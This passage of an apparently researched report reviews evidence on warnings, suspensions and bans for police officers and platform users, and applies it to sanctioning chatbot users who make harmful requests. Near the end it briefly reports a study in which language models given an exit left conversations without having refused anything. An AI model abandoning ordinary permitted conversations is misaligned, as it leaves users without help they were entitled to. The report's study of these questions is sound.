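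A simpler explanation is that departments punish their worst officers most. Suppose sanctions have no effect on 200 officers. Half have minor records and a 20% chance of another upheld complaint, and half have serious records and a 50% chance. The department severely sanctions 80 of the serious group and 20 of the minor group. Of those 100 officers, 44 would have another upheld complaint, compared with 26 of the other 100. Even if severe sanctions prevented a quarter of those 44 cases, the severely sanctioned group would still look worse, by 33 to 26. The study accounted for some characteristics of the officers and complaints, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if the department was reacting to something not recorded in the data.

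A chatbot company would have the same problem if it compared suspended users with users who only got a warning. The suspended users will probably reoffend more, regardless of the suspension's effect.

In *Does Discipline Decrease Police Misconduct?*, Rozema and Schanzenbach (2023) were more hopeful. Using data on civilian allegations in Chicago, they found strong evidence that an officer's misconduct fell after investigators upheld an allegation. The fall did not seem to come from officers being moved to desk duty or doing less work. They attribute it partly to closer oversight and partly to worries about promotion, pay and desirable assignments. This does not necessarily contradict the 2014 study, because an official finding of misconduct could improve behaviour even if a heavier sanction added nothing.

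Mikdash (2023), in *The Impact of Internal Oversight on Arrest and Use of Force*, found no effect in another large American city. One strength of the design is that dispatchers there must send the nearest officer to an emergency call, so officers under investigation cannot avoid difficult calls. Mikdash looked for a sudden change in arrests and use of force when someone filed a complaint, and also compared investigated officers with colleagues who had not been investigated. The sample included 776 investigated officers.

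Arrests and use of force did not change detectably after a complaint. The main estimates rule out a fall in use of force of more than 25%, and a version with a longer period before and after the complaint rules out a fall of more than 12%. Mikdash also found no effect when investigators upheld the complaint, or when the department responded with counselling, training, a written reprimand or a suspension.

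Mikdash concludes that the current system of internal oversight has no impact on police behaviour, but that is too broad, for reasons in the paper's own data:

- Investigators upheld 52% of the officers' first complaints in the period, or about 400. Only 1% of the upheld complaints concerned excessive force, which is roughly four officers. Most complaints concerned internal matters such as neglect of duty, and there is little reason to expect a reprimand for neglect of duty to reduce the use of force.
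- The "after" period starts when someone files the complaint, but a finding took 60 days on average. Part of the supposed effect of a suspension therefore comes from weeks before the officer knew about it.
- The estimates for individual sanctions are imprecise. After complaints that led to suspension, arrests were 24% higher and use of force 10% higher, yet neither change was clear enough to count as an effect. A substantial fall could be equally hard to detect.

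The study also did not test whether sanctions prevented further complaints, which is closer to what Rozema and Schanzenbach measured. It reports that 89% of the investigated officers had more than one complaint between 2014 and 2021. This is not a reoffence rate, because it includes complaints that investigators rejected. It also doesn't show how many officers would have had another complaint without an investigation.

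None of these results applies directly to chatbots. Officers in Chicago had pay, promotion and assignments to protect, while a chatbot user mostly risks losing an account that is easy to replace.

Dismissal also removes the offender, but researchers disagree about how much that reduces misconduct. One analysis listed in Invisible Institute's *Academic work citing CPDP* found that removing predictably problematic officers would probably not reduce citizen complaints much, and recommended that early-warning systems focus mainly on deterrence. Schanzenbach places more emphasis on these officers, who account for an outsized share of high-profile incidents. Both views can be right if a few officers cause many of the most serious incidents while the rest of the force draws most of the complaints. Closing the worst chatbot accounts could likewise prevent serious harm without greatly reducing the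 total number of violations.

### Discipline without punishment

Some employers have tried to keep the steps and drop the penalties. Campbell, Fleming and Grote (1985) promoted this approach in *Discipline Without Punishment*, published in the *Harvard Business Review*. Supervisors give "reminders" instead of warnings, and talk about the employee's responsibility to meet the standard. The final step is a day at home on full pay instead of an unpaid suspension. The employee returns having decided either to commit to the job and its rules or to leave. *To Punish or Not to Punish?* (Osigweh and Hutchison, 1990) describes a similar system called "positive discipline".

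A paid day off is an odd last step under the deterrence condition, because the day itself is no punishment and may even be welcome. The threat is dismissal, which an employee who breaks the rules again can expect. The paid day makes that clear without giving the employee a new grievance about lost wages, so it addresses the problem Rollinson and colleagues identified, that some employees think their manager wants retribution.

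The evidence that the system works comes largely from people with an interest in it. According to the publisher of *Discipline Without Punishment* (Grote, 2006), the system turned a Frito-Lay snack factory troubled by sabotage into a productive one. Grote developed the system and runs a consulting firm. Even if the factory improved as much as the publisher says, the paid day off may not be the reason. The company also coached supervisors for two days in how to raise problems without confrontation, and reviewed and simplified dozens of policies. A factory that adopts a new system during a crisis is also likely to improve somewhat as the crisis passes. To isolate the effect of the paid day off, an employer would have to introduce it at some sites, keep the unpaid suspension at similar ones, and compare how many employees broke the rules again.

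## What warnings and explanations do to users of online platforms

Online platforms can warn a random half of their rule-breakers, leave the other half alone and compare what the two groups post afterwards. Employers rarely run such comparisons. Most of the evidence on mild sanctions comes from Twitter (now X), Facebook, Nextdoor and Reddit, and it mainly concerns offensive posts. The people in these studies were usually being cruel to other people rather than to a machine, and few were seeking help with something dangerous.

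### Prompts before posting

The mildest step is to prompt users before they commit an offence. In *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021), Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico tested a prompt that appeared when a Twitter user was about to send a reply that an algorithm rated as offensive. The prompt showed the draft again and let the user edit it, delete it or send it anyway without penalty.

Over six weeks in early 2021, the experiment enrolled 219,052 users, each when they first wrote an offensive reply. A random half saw prompts and the other half never did. Users in the prompt group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the other group. Their total number of replies did not change detectably. All three researchers worked for Twitter, which funded the study.

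Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and edited 22%. In a sample of 100 edited replies, 37 became less offensive, 60 stayed equally offensive (some users just put asterisks in a swear word) and three became more offensive.

The prompts also had some effect on later behaviour. In the prompt group, 4.3% fewer users wrote a second offensive reply, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. But the replies that users cancelled or cleaned up account for roughly 0.32 of the total fall of 0.40 per person, so most of the benefit probably came from the replies people were writing when the prompt appeared.

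Users also became more likely to send a reply unchanged the more often they saw the prompt. If a chatbot shows the same warning after every violation, that warning will probably lose its effect too.

### Removing a comment and warning its author

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied a firmer step, the automatic hiding and deletion of Facebook comments. Facebook's software scores how likely each comment is to break the rules on violence and incitement. Above one score, Facebook hides the comment without telling its author. Above a higher score, it deletes the comment and sends the author a warning.

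A comment that scores just above the deletion threshold is almost identical to one just below it. If the people who posted them then behave differently, the likely cause is the deletion and the warning. The study used this near-random split in place of an experiment. It covered 412 million comments that 1.3 million American adults posted in the summer of 2022.

Among people with no recent violations, deleting a comment and sending a warning roughly halved the number of further comments hidden or deleted over the next seven days. People whose comments scored just below the deletion threshold averaged 0.23 such comments, and deletion with a warning reduced that by about 0.12. This was partly because the warned people commented about a third less that week.

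The paper calls the effect on rule-breaking long-lasting, because it was still statistically clear after 28 days. However, the estimates are running totals:

| Days since the warning | Violations prevented so far, per person |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.117 |
| 14 | 0.144 |
| 21 | 0.196 |
| 28 | 0.192 |

The warning prevented about 60% of its 28-day total of violations in the first week, and the total did not grow in the fourth. At the first week's rate, it would have reached 0.47 by day 28. People did not make up for the violations they had skipped, but the warning seems to have lost much of its effect within a month. The unwarned authors may also have calmed down on their own, which would have left fewer violations to prevent.

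Facebook warned people with a recent violation and also stopped them from posting for 24 hours. Their later violations fell by a similar amount, 0.107 per person in the first week and 0.277 over 28 days, not counting the suspension itself. This doesn't show that the suspension was necessary, because no repeat offender got only a warning.

In the Facebook study, hiding comments had no detectable effect on the people who wrote them, which makes sense if they didn't know about it. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports a related result from two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users each. In the stronger trial, half the users had a filter that cut the offensive posts they saw by 95%. Over 60 days, they wrote about as many offensive posts as the other half. But Nextdoor randomised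 whose feeds were filtered, not whose posts were hidden, so the trials mainly show that seeing less abuse doesn't make people less abusive. The Facebook study is better evidence that a secret sanction has no effect on the person who receives it.

The Facebook study cannot separate the effect of removing a comment from the effect of the warning that came with it. A review, *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025), suggests that removal may work only when the platform also tells users how to appeal and what will happen next time. The closest equivalent to removal in a chatbot is refusal, which users notice even without a warning. A designer needs to know how much a warning adds to a refusal, which the Facebook study does not measure.

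### Warnings of suspension

Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (*Short of Suspension*, 2021) tested the warning by itself. They needed people who could believe that Twitter might suspend them, so they looked for users who followed someone Twitter had just suspended.

In July 2020 the researchers collected 600,000 tweets that contained at least one word from a dictionary of hateful terms. From the users who posted them, they picked 5,754 whose accounts were created that year, since they expected Twitter to suspend new accounts more often. They saved these accounts' follower lists, and within two weeks Twitter had suspended 59 of the accounts. The researchers then took the followers of 27 suspended accounts and kept those who had used a hateful term in at least 3% of their recent tweets. That left 4,327 people, whom they randomly assigned to receive one of six warnings or none.

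Each warning was a public tweet from an account with about 100 followers that the researchers had set up. It named the suspended account, gave hateful language as the suspected reason, and warned that the recipient could be next. The six versions formed three pairs, with a strong and a weak version of each theme:

- **Cost:** how much a suspension would hurt the recipient.
- **Credibility:** how believable the threat of suspension was.
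- **Legitimacy:** how much right the sender seemed to have to give the warning. In the weak version, the sender admitted to not knowing much about Twitter.

Over the following week, the share of tweets with hateful language fell by 0.7 percentage points among people who got any warning, a drop of about 10% from the pre-experiment average of 7%. For someone who tweeted eight times a day, the sample's average, that is a drop from about 4.1 hateful tweets a week to 3.7. The researchers found no effect over a month.

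The strong legitimacy message did best, with a fall of perhaps 15–20%. But each version went to only about 600 people, and the differences between versions were small enough to be due to chance, so they are not a good basis for choosing a warning's wording.

Neither of the messages about cost had a statistically clear effect, which the deterrence theory behind the experiment does not easily explain. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may have made people think about their language instead of frightening them. The Twitter prompts fit this explanation because they reduced offensive replies without threatening a penalty.

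Two features of the experiment make it hard to predict what a chatbot company's warning would do. The sender was a stranger, whereas an official warning could be more effective or provoke more anger. Recipients also learned that someone they followed had lost an account, and a chatbot company could hardly give its users such an example without exposing another customer.

### Reporting hateful posts

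Jiménez-Durán (2021), in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, seems to contradict these results. The experiment used 6,148 tweets from the summer of 2020, each by a different user, and 98% of them contained a slur about disability. Jiménez-Durán reported a random half to Twitter as hateful and tracked all the users for three weeks. Hateful tweets made up about the same share of posts in both groups, and the reported users spent no less time on Twitter. The reported users showed signs of posting fewer hateful tweets in the first few days, but this difference had disappeared by the end.

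The paper's conclusion that content moderation does not seem to moderate users is too strong, because reporting a tweet rarely led to a sanction. Twitter removed 3.5% of the reported tweets and 2.1% of the others, so the reports caused a removal for only about 14 in every 1,000 authors. Even if all 14 had stopped posting hateful tweets, the group's average would have fallen by only about 1.4%, too little to detect in an experiment of this size.

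Some reported users probably received sanctions that outsiders couldn't see, such as a temporary account lock. Twitter told Jiménez-Durán that it had found violations by 8.8% of the reported accounts. Even if a sanction had halved hateful posting by all of these users, the average across reported accounts would have fallen by only about 4%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a sanction affects the person who receives it. Yildirim's warnings, by contrast, went to everyone in the groups assigned to receive them.

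Reporting did help the people attacked in the tweets, who spent about 13% more time on Twitter over the three weeks if Jiménez-Durán had reported the tweet. This benefit wouldn't carry over to a private chat, where nobody else sees the insult.

### Explanations for removals on Reddit

Reddit consists of separate communities whose volunteer moderators remove posts and sometimes say why. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million posts and found that people who got an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed users after moderators had removed their posts. Those who had received an explanation or read the rules were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again.

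Neither study shows that the explanations caused the difference. Moderators may explain more often when someone seems to have made an honest mistake, and such a person is less likely to break the rules again anyway.

*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of explanation, using 11.8 million moderation messages from 2021 to 2025. Users were more likely to keep posting without further trouble after a message from a bot than after one from a human moderator or a shared moderators' account. The researchers think people take automatic enforcement less personally.

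The bots' advantage may partly reflect the different problems that bots and humans handle. About 55% of the bots' messages concerned account issues, such as an account that was too new to post, which often resolve themselves with time. The share was 15–18% for the other two groups. The bots' advantage appeared within every type of violation, and it was larger for harmful or illegal content than for formatting mistakes. But only about 0.5% of the bots' messages dealt with harmful content, and moderators may have handled the most difficult cases themselves.

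Zhou and colleagues found that longer messages were associated with more repeat violations, especially when the content was harmful or illegal. They suggest that a long justification makes the intervention feel more serious and provokes resistance. But it is equally plausible that moderators write longer messages to people who have already caused a lot of trouble. Everyone in the data received some kind of message, so the study cannot show whether an explanation is better than none.

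### Perceived fairness and reoffending

Explanations might also work by making enforcement feel fair. In *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022) surveyed people whom Twitter had recently required to delete a tweet for hateful conduct, abuse or promoting self-harm. Twitter showed a survey invitation to 186,405 of them, and 10,487 (5.6%) started the survey. According to Twitter's records, 22% of the respondents broke a rule again in the next 90 days.

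The answers support treating a first offence as a possible mistake. About a third of respondents said they had thought the tweet was appropriate, and 18.5% said they were defending themselves or someone else. Only 1.6% said they wanted to harm someone. A quarter either thought Twitter had no rules about behaviour or did not know whether it had any, although it had just enforced one against them. Telling people the rules seems to help. *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* cites at least three field experiments in which doing so reduced rule-breaking and other harmful behaviour.

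People who thought the process was fair were less likely to reoffend, but the link was very weak (between −0.05 and −0.07, where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect one). Perceived fairness and earlier violations together explained only 3% of the variation in reoffending. The researchers say their design cannot show cause and effect, yet they also describe procedural justice as effective on online platforms.

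Even this weak link may overstate the effect of fair treatment, because someone's attitude to the rules can influence both their opinion of the process and their later conduct. Take 1,000 sanctioned users, and suppose that fairness has no effect on any of them:

| | Users | Consider the process fair | Reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the rules | 500 | 60% | 14% |
| Resent the rules | 500 | 20% | 30% |

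Of the 400 users who consider the process fair, 72 (18%) reoffend. Of the other 600, 148 (about 25%) reoffend. The correlation between considering the process fair and reoffending is about −0.08, slightly stronger than in the survey, even though treating these users more fairly would not change how many reoffend.

The researchers adjusted for earlier violations and, in one version of the analysis, for how much respondents valued free speech and safety. The link remained, but a few survey questions can't capture every relevant attitude. False positives could also contribute to it. A user whom Twitter sanctions by mistake will probably call the process unfair, and if Twitter repeats the mistake, it will record a second offence.

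Fair treatment is still worth providing for its own sake, but this survey gives companies little reason to expect it to reduce violations by much.

### Warnings on searches for illegal material

These studies all deal mainly with what people say to or about others. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) offers the closest parallel to a harmful request. It covers a search engine on Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. Of about 20 million searches, just over three million triggered a warning because they contained banned terms connected with child sexual abuse material.

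A search engine randomly varied its warning about banned searches from day to day. Every alternative version led more people to click links to sources of help than a neutral message did. But when the search engine introduced redesigned warnings across the service, the rate of banned searches did not change detectably.

The study compared warnings with other warnings, so it doesn't show whether a warning is better than none. The search engine was anonymous and had no accounts to suspend, so no firmer step could follow its warnings. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about judging redirection by how many users accept the help offered, because that number can rise while harmful requests continue at the same rate.

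### How many warned users never reoffend

Strike systems like those of YouTube and Facebook's owner, Meta, make it easy to calculate the share of users who get a warning and never get another strike. Like the falling notice counts in France, a high share can't show that warnings work unless it is compared with an estimate of what the same people would have done without a warning.

In the Twitter prompt experiment, 64% of users who saw a prompt did not write a second offensive reply during the six weeks, compared with 62% of users who never saw one. Reporting only the 64% would be misleading because it would look like a success.

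The Facebook data support the same conclusion. Commenters whose comments scored just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted in the following week, so at least 77% had none. Most of these commenters had received no warning.

Some users who get no warning still stop breaking the rules, or appear to, for several reasons. One in ten respondents to the Twitter survey said they had lost their temper, which may not happen again for months. Others leave the platform or break the rules again without anyone noticing.

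Platforms could measure how many users stop without a warning by exempting some users from moderation, but they have a good reason not to. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that such exemptions leave up posts that may hurt other people. A chatbot company can avoid most of this problem by having the model refuse every harmful request and showing the warning to only a random half of the users who make one.

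## What suspensions and bans do to users of online platforms

A suspension disrupts a user more than a warning, which takes a few seconds to dismiss. The best evidence on how long a suspension should last comes from Roblox, an online service where people build games, play them and talk to one another. *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) reports two experiments that ran there for 26 days in July and August 2024. All three researchers worked for Roblox at the time.

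### How the Roblox experiments worked

Every case began when one player reported another. Automatic classifiers and human moderators reviewed the report, and Roblox then randomly gave the offender a shorter or longer suspension, with equal probability. Experiment 1 compared one-hour and one-day suspensions for people with their first violation in a month. Experiment 2 compared one-day and three-day suspensions for people with their second. The violations included bullying, harassment and scams, according to Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior*. Roblox excluded extremely serious violations and anyone under 13.

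Many players have several accounts. If Roblox had randomised by account, the same person might have received a one-hour suspension on one account and a one-day suspension on another, which could have distorted the comparison. Roblox therefore used its detection system to group accounts that seemed to belong to one person, and randomly assigned each group one suspension length. The researchers also measured reoffending across each group.

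Longer suspensions led to less reoffending in both experiments:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 511,304 | 262,745 |
| Suspensions compared | 1 hour and 1 day | 1 day and 3 days |
| Reoffence rate after the shorter one | 27.0% | 47.2% |
| Reoffence rate after the longer one | 25.2% | 43.4% |
| Absolute reduction | 1.8 percentage points | 3.8 percentage points |
| Relative reduction | 6.7% | 8.1% |

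The longer suspension kept about 18 of every 1,000 people from reoffending during experiment 1 and 38 during experiment 2. In experiment 1, about 56 people served an extra 23 hours for each person kept from reoffending. If a tenth of those 56 were false positives, five or six harmless people were suspended for nearly a day longer.

Total playing time on Roblox did not change detectably in either experiment, although people with no earlier violations played about 5% less after a one-day suspension than after a one-hour one. Northeastern University reports that the findings have informed Roblox's suspension policies.

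### Prevented or postponed

The overall reoffence rates understate how many people eventually reoffend, because someone suspended near the end of the experiment had only a few days left in which to do it. Among people whom the researchers could follow for longer, the rates were higher and the benefit of a longer suspension shrank:

| Days since the suspension began | 1 hour | 1 day | Relative reduction | 1 day (second violation) | 3 days (second violation) | Relative reduction |
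|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20.5% | 18.6% | 9.3% | 38.2% | 33.5% | 12.2% |
| 14 | 30.8% | 29.0% | 5.7% | 53.9% | 50.1% | 7.2% |
| 21 | 38.6% | 37.4% | 3.1% | 63.0% | 60.1% | 4.6% |

Gleason and colleagues conclude that the effect fades but lasts at least three weeks. However, their figures are running totals counted from the start of the suspension. Someone suspended for a day has 23 fewer hours to break a rule than someone suspended for an hour, so the longer suspension would look more effective for a while even if it changed nobody's attitude.

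The table gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. In the one-hour group, the share of people who had reoffended grew by about 1.1 points a day between day 14 and day 21. If a one-day suspension only delayed reoffending by a day, the one-day group's share would be about 1.1 points lower on day 21, and the actual gap was 1.2. In experiment 2, the same calculation gives a gap of 2.6 points for two extra days, and the actual gap was 2.9.

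A pause could therefore explain most of the gap that remained after three weeks, but only if nobody could get around the suspension. If many people could, deterrence explains more of it. The calculation is also rough because the figures for day 14 and day 21 come from partly different users.

A pause works better against insults than against requests for weapon instructions. Someone who insults a chatbot in anger may have calmed down by the next day, but someone who wants the instructions can ask again.

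### Violations during a suspension

After the shorter suspension had expired, the reoffence rate among people still serving the longer one was 33% lower than among those given the shorter one in experiment 1, and 26% lower in experiment 2. The reduction would have been 100% if nobody could get around a suspension. Gleason and colleagues infer that people probably switched to other accounts.

The researchers did not observe account switching directly, and some of the account groups may contain more than one person. In experiment 2, the one-day group averaged 334 hours of play over 12.4 active days, or 27 hours per active day, so some account groups must have had several accounts in use at once. A violation during a suspension could therefore have come from the suspended player's brother or sister.

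A chatbot company that cannot link accounts would not detect a suspended user's switch to a new account. It would record one suspended user who had stopped breaking the rules and one unrelated new customer.

### First-time and frequent violators

Experiment 1 included people with long records, as long as they had not broken a rule in the past month. The researchers split them by the number of earlier violations:

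| Earlier violations | Reoffence rate after 1 hour | Reoffence rate after 1 day | Relative reduction | Fewer reoffenders per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 11.2% | 12.6% | 16 |
| 1–4 | 20.9% | 19.0% | 9.0% | 19 |
| 5 or more | 41.5% | 39.7% | 4.4% | 18 |

The longer suspension stopped about as many people per 1,000 from reoffending among frequent violators as among first-time violators. Gleason and colleagues conclude that longer suspensions work best on first-time violators, but this is true only in relative terms, because so few first-time violators reoffend anyway that the same reduction is a larger percentage. These figures are no reason to think that longer suspensions are wasted on frequent violators.

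### Why later steps look worse than they are

Frequent violators make up a larger share of users at the next step of a ladder because they are more likely to reoffend. About 28% of the people in experiment 1 had no earlier violations, 31% had one to four, and 41% were frequent violators, with five or more. If 1,000 people with this mix of histories received one-hour suspensions, 36 first-time violators, 65 people with one to four earlier violations, and 170 frequent violators would reoffend. Frequent violators would then make up 63% of the people who reach the next step. In experiment 2, where everyone had broken a rule twice within a month, they made up 72%.

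This selection can make a useful sanction look harmful. Both experiments included a one-day suspension. Of the people who received it after their first violation in a month, 25% reoffended, compared with 47% of those who received it after their second. Random assignment showed that longer suspensions reduced reoffending, but a simple comparison of the mildest and firmest sanctions could suggest that they provoke people, because 27% reoffended after one hour and 43% after three days. The 2014 police study may have had the same problem.

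### What the experiments did not compare

Everyone in both experiments received a suspension, so the results do not show whether a suspension is better than a warning or no sanction. Gleason and colleagues cite one earlier study, which found that users of a chat platform committed fewer offences after a suspension. They note that it reported no key difference between one-day and two-day suspensions. The study was observational, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

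The experiments support longer suspensions, at least up to three days, but they do not show that suspensions should get longer with each violation. Three days worked better than one day for a second violation, but nobody received three days for a first violation, where the extra days might have helped just as much. To test escalation, Roblox would have had to assign people to a whole sequence of suspensions at their first violation, with some getting one hour, then one day, then three days, and others getting one day every time.

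### Closing forums on Reddit

Permanent bans are harder to study, because platforms do not impose them at random and a banned person disappears from the platform's data. Much of the research concerns Reddit, which sometimes closes a forum but leaves its members' accounts open. Researchers can then see what people do after losing a place to misbehave, which is a milder sanction than losing an account.

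In 2015 Reddit banned two forums: r/fatpeoplehate, which ridiculed overweight people, and a violently racist forum. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) compared the two forums' members with similar users of other forums. After the ban, 21% of the r/fatpeoplehate members stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of their comparison group. For the racist forum, the figures were 19% and 16%. Among the members who stayed, the use of hateful words typical of the two forums fell by at least 80%. Hate speech did not change significantly in the other forums that many of them moved to.

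The 80% drop probably overstates how much people changed. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) point out in *Can hate speech be banned online?* that the earlier study included what people had written inside the banned forums. Suppose someone posted eight hateful comments a week in a banned forum and two elsewhere on Reddit. If they kept posting only those two after the ban, their total would fall by 80% even though their behavior on the rest of Reddit had not changed.

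In June 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 more forums. Two studies of this ban counted only comments outside the closed forums, and both found smaller changes. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024) followed 16,540 regular members of 15 popular closed forums. Among those who stayed on Reddit, toxicity scores fell by an average of 4.1% relative to a comparison group. Di Lizia and Shevchenko followed about 189,000 people who had commented in the closed forums and found that their use of slurs fell by about 20%. The results are compatible because toxicity scores also measure ordinary rudeness, which Reddit had not set out to ban.

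Some people became more toxic after the ban, which the average does not show. In the study by Cima and colleagues, toxicity scores rose by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 for about 5% of members, a large increase for a group that averaged 0.147 before the ban. Most people whose toxicity rose sharply did not post much more than before, which limited the damage.

The studies differ on whether the ban drove people away. Cima and colleagues report that 15.6% of members left Reddit, compared with about 2% of the comparison group, and that those who left had been more toxic than those who stayed. Di Lizia and Shevchenko found no extra departures. Timing may explain part of the difference. Cima and colleagues counted people as having left if they had commented in the seven months before the ban but not in the seven months after. Reddit had already stopped most members of r/The_Donald, one of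 the banned forums, from posting there in February 2020, and many had moved to their own website. About 24% of the forum's regular members left Reddit, compared with 10% for r/ChapoTrapHouse, the largest group in the study. Some of the r/The_Donald members may have left before the ban in June.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko suggest that slurs fell because members had been carrying the language of the closed forums into other discussions, and lost the habit once the forums were gone. Deterrence seems a less likely explanation, because Reddit had punished forums rather than individuals. The fall also took about ten weeks to level off, whereas fear of punishment would probably have reduced slurs at once. A chatbot user talks only to the model and has no such group to lose, so this benefit would not carry over to chatbots.

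### Banning influencers from Twitter

A ban can also affect people who keep their accounts. Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter*, studied what happened after Twitter permanently banned Alex Jones, Milo Yiannopoulos and Owen Benjamin, three public figures known for conspiracy theories or harassment. They compared the six months before each ban with the six months after:

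- Tweets about the three men fell by 92% on average.
- Their supporters tweeted less, with a median drop of about 13%.
- The toxicity of the supporters' tweets fell by about 6%.

The figures for supporters account for earlier trends, but bans of famous people attract news coverage and often coincide with other events, so the ban may not be the only cause. These figures also don't show whether the banned men behaved any better.

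Bans on social media partly protect other users, which is a much weaker argument for banning someone from a private chat. Closing a chatbot account can mainly prevent what its owner would have done with the model, so its value depends on where that person goes next.

### Moving to other sites

Reddit restricted r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters, and banned r/Incels, a forum for men who saw themselves as doomed to rejection by women. Members of both forums moved to websites of their own. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after. Daily posts fell by about 55% for the Trump supporters and 73% for the incels, and both communities attracted fewer newcomers.

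The average number of posts per person, however, rose from 37 to 73 in the first community and from 20 to 181 in the second, because casual members had not followed. The researchers tracked people who kept the same username. These people had been unusually active on Reddit to begin with, and their own posting typically fell after the move, by about 43% among the Trump supporters and 31% among the incels. The same selection fills the later steps of an escalation ladder with persistent users.

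Among posts by Trump supporters that mentioned favourite targets such as Democrats, the share that was toxic rose by about 40% relative to its earlier level. The incel community showed no significant change.

Studies of other moves are just as mixed:

- **Voat:** Most members of a banned conspiracy forum had written about 20% toxic messages on Reddit, and wrote almost 40% on Voat, according to *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023).
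- **Gab:** Ali (2021) studied people who moved to this loosely moderated network after Twitter or Reddit had suspended them. They became more active and more toxic there, but lost much of their audience.
- **Gettr:** People banned from Twitter were five times as active on Gettr as people who could still use both, according to *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*. That is partly to be expected, since they had lost the alternative. Toxicity did not rise substantially over time, and people who used both networks were more toxic on Twitter, where they had political opponents to abuse.

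When a banned user moves to another site, that site's rules and members probably influence their behaviour as much as the ban does. The user may become nastier among like-minded people who encourage it, or calmer if there is nobody to argue with.

Even shutting down a whole network may only move its users to other networks. Parler, another fringe network, was offline from 11 January to 25 February 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* reports that other fringe networks grew while it was offline. According to *Content Moderation in Online Platforms* (Horta Ribeiro, 2024), Parler's users became more likely to visit those networks on a given day, and their overall use of fringe social media did not fall significantly.

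Moving to another service is probably easier for a chatbot user than for a social network user. People who leave a large social network give up an audience that a small site often cannot replace, while a chatbot user looking for dangerous instructions needs only one other model that will provide them.

### Returning under a new account

A banned person can also return to the same site with a new account. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, identified 8,551 people who did this on Wikipedia and were banned again. Before the first ban, their accounts had typically been active for 18 days and made 15 edits, compared with four hours and three edits for other banned accounts. The future evaders also swore less and were less likely to have obscene usernames. People who had put more time into the site were therefore more likely to return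 than the crudest vandals.

The researchers used such signs to train a model to predict, at the time of a ban, who would return. Given one user who later evaded a ban and one who did not, the model would rank the evader as more likely to return 78% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It could help a company decide which bans to follow up, but it is too unreliable to justify a harsher penalty before a user has evaded a ban.

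The sample leaves out anyone who returned and then followed the rules, which a company might consider a success. It also leaves out evaders whom Wikipedia never caught, and there may be many. Niverthi and colleagues cite a figure from Reddit that moderators identify only 10% of evaders. At that rate, a platform that catches 50 returning users after 1,000 bans would have about 500. Its records would show a return rate of 5% instead of about 50%, making a ban look like the most effective step on the ladder.

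## Setting the rules: purpose, number of steps and what counts as a repeat

A company can't decide how many steps a ladder needs until it knows what the ladder is for. There are four likely purposes:

| Purpose | Steps it needs | What the company has to keep track of |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing a harmful answer | One: refusal or redirection, as often as necessary | The current conversation |
| Changing the user's conduct | At least three: refusal, a warning, and a sanction that makes the warning believable | Violations across conversations |
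| Protecting other people | Two: refusal, then a review by staff who can close the account or contact the police | Signs of intent across conversations |
| Sparing the model | Two: redirection, then ending the conversation | The current conversation, and whether the abuse resumes in a new one |

If the company only wants to withhold bomb instructions, the tenth request needs the same response as the first. If it also wants to change the user's conduct, it has to tell the user what will happen next and be able to do it. Each extra warning allows another attempt without a penalty. A step is worth adding if it gives the user new information or the company better evidence, and a third identical warning does little of either.

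Protecting other people may require a step beyond the account, such as alerting the authorities. In June 2025 OpenAI's automatic tools flagged a user's graphic descriptions of gun violence. According to 512 Pixels' *Sam Altman Apologizes to British Columbia Community*, several reviewers urged the company's leaders to alert local officials, but OpenAI only closed the account, and the user opened another. The following February that person carried out a shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. Closing the account did not prevent the attack, and nobody can know whether a call to the police would have. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes an apology from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for not making one. OpenAI has since reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, without a breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals,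 Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

The newest purpose is to protect the model itself. Anthropic let Claude end conversations mainly as part of its research on AI welfare, while saying that it was highly uncertain whether such models have any moral status. Ensign, Fish and Sleight (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, gave models a way to leave conversations and found many cases where a model left without having refused anything. This purpose therefore needs its own trigger, because counting only refusals would miss those conversations.

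### How a chat differs from the settings studied

A chatbot company can be more patient than a social network with someone who may be innocent, because its model can refuse to write a threat in the first place. On Facebook, a threat may frighten someone before a moderator removes it.

How patient it can be depends on how reliably the model refuses. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the risk grows with the number of attempts:

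| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds | Attempts possible before the overall risk exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 2 |
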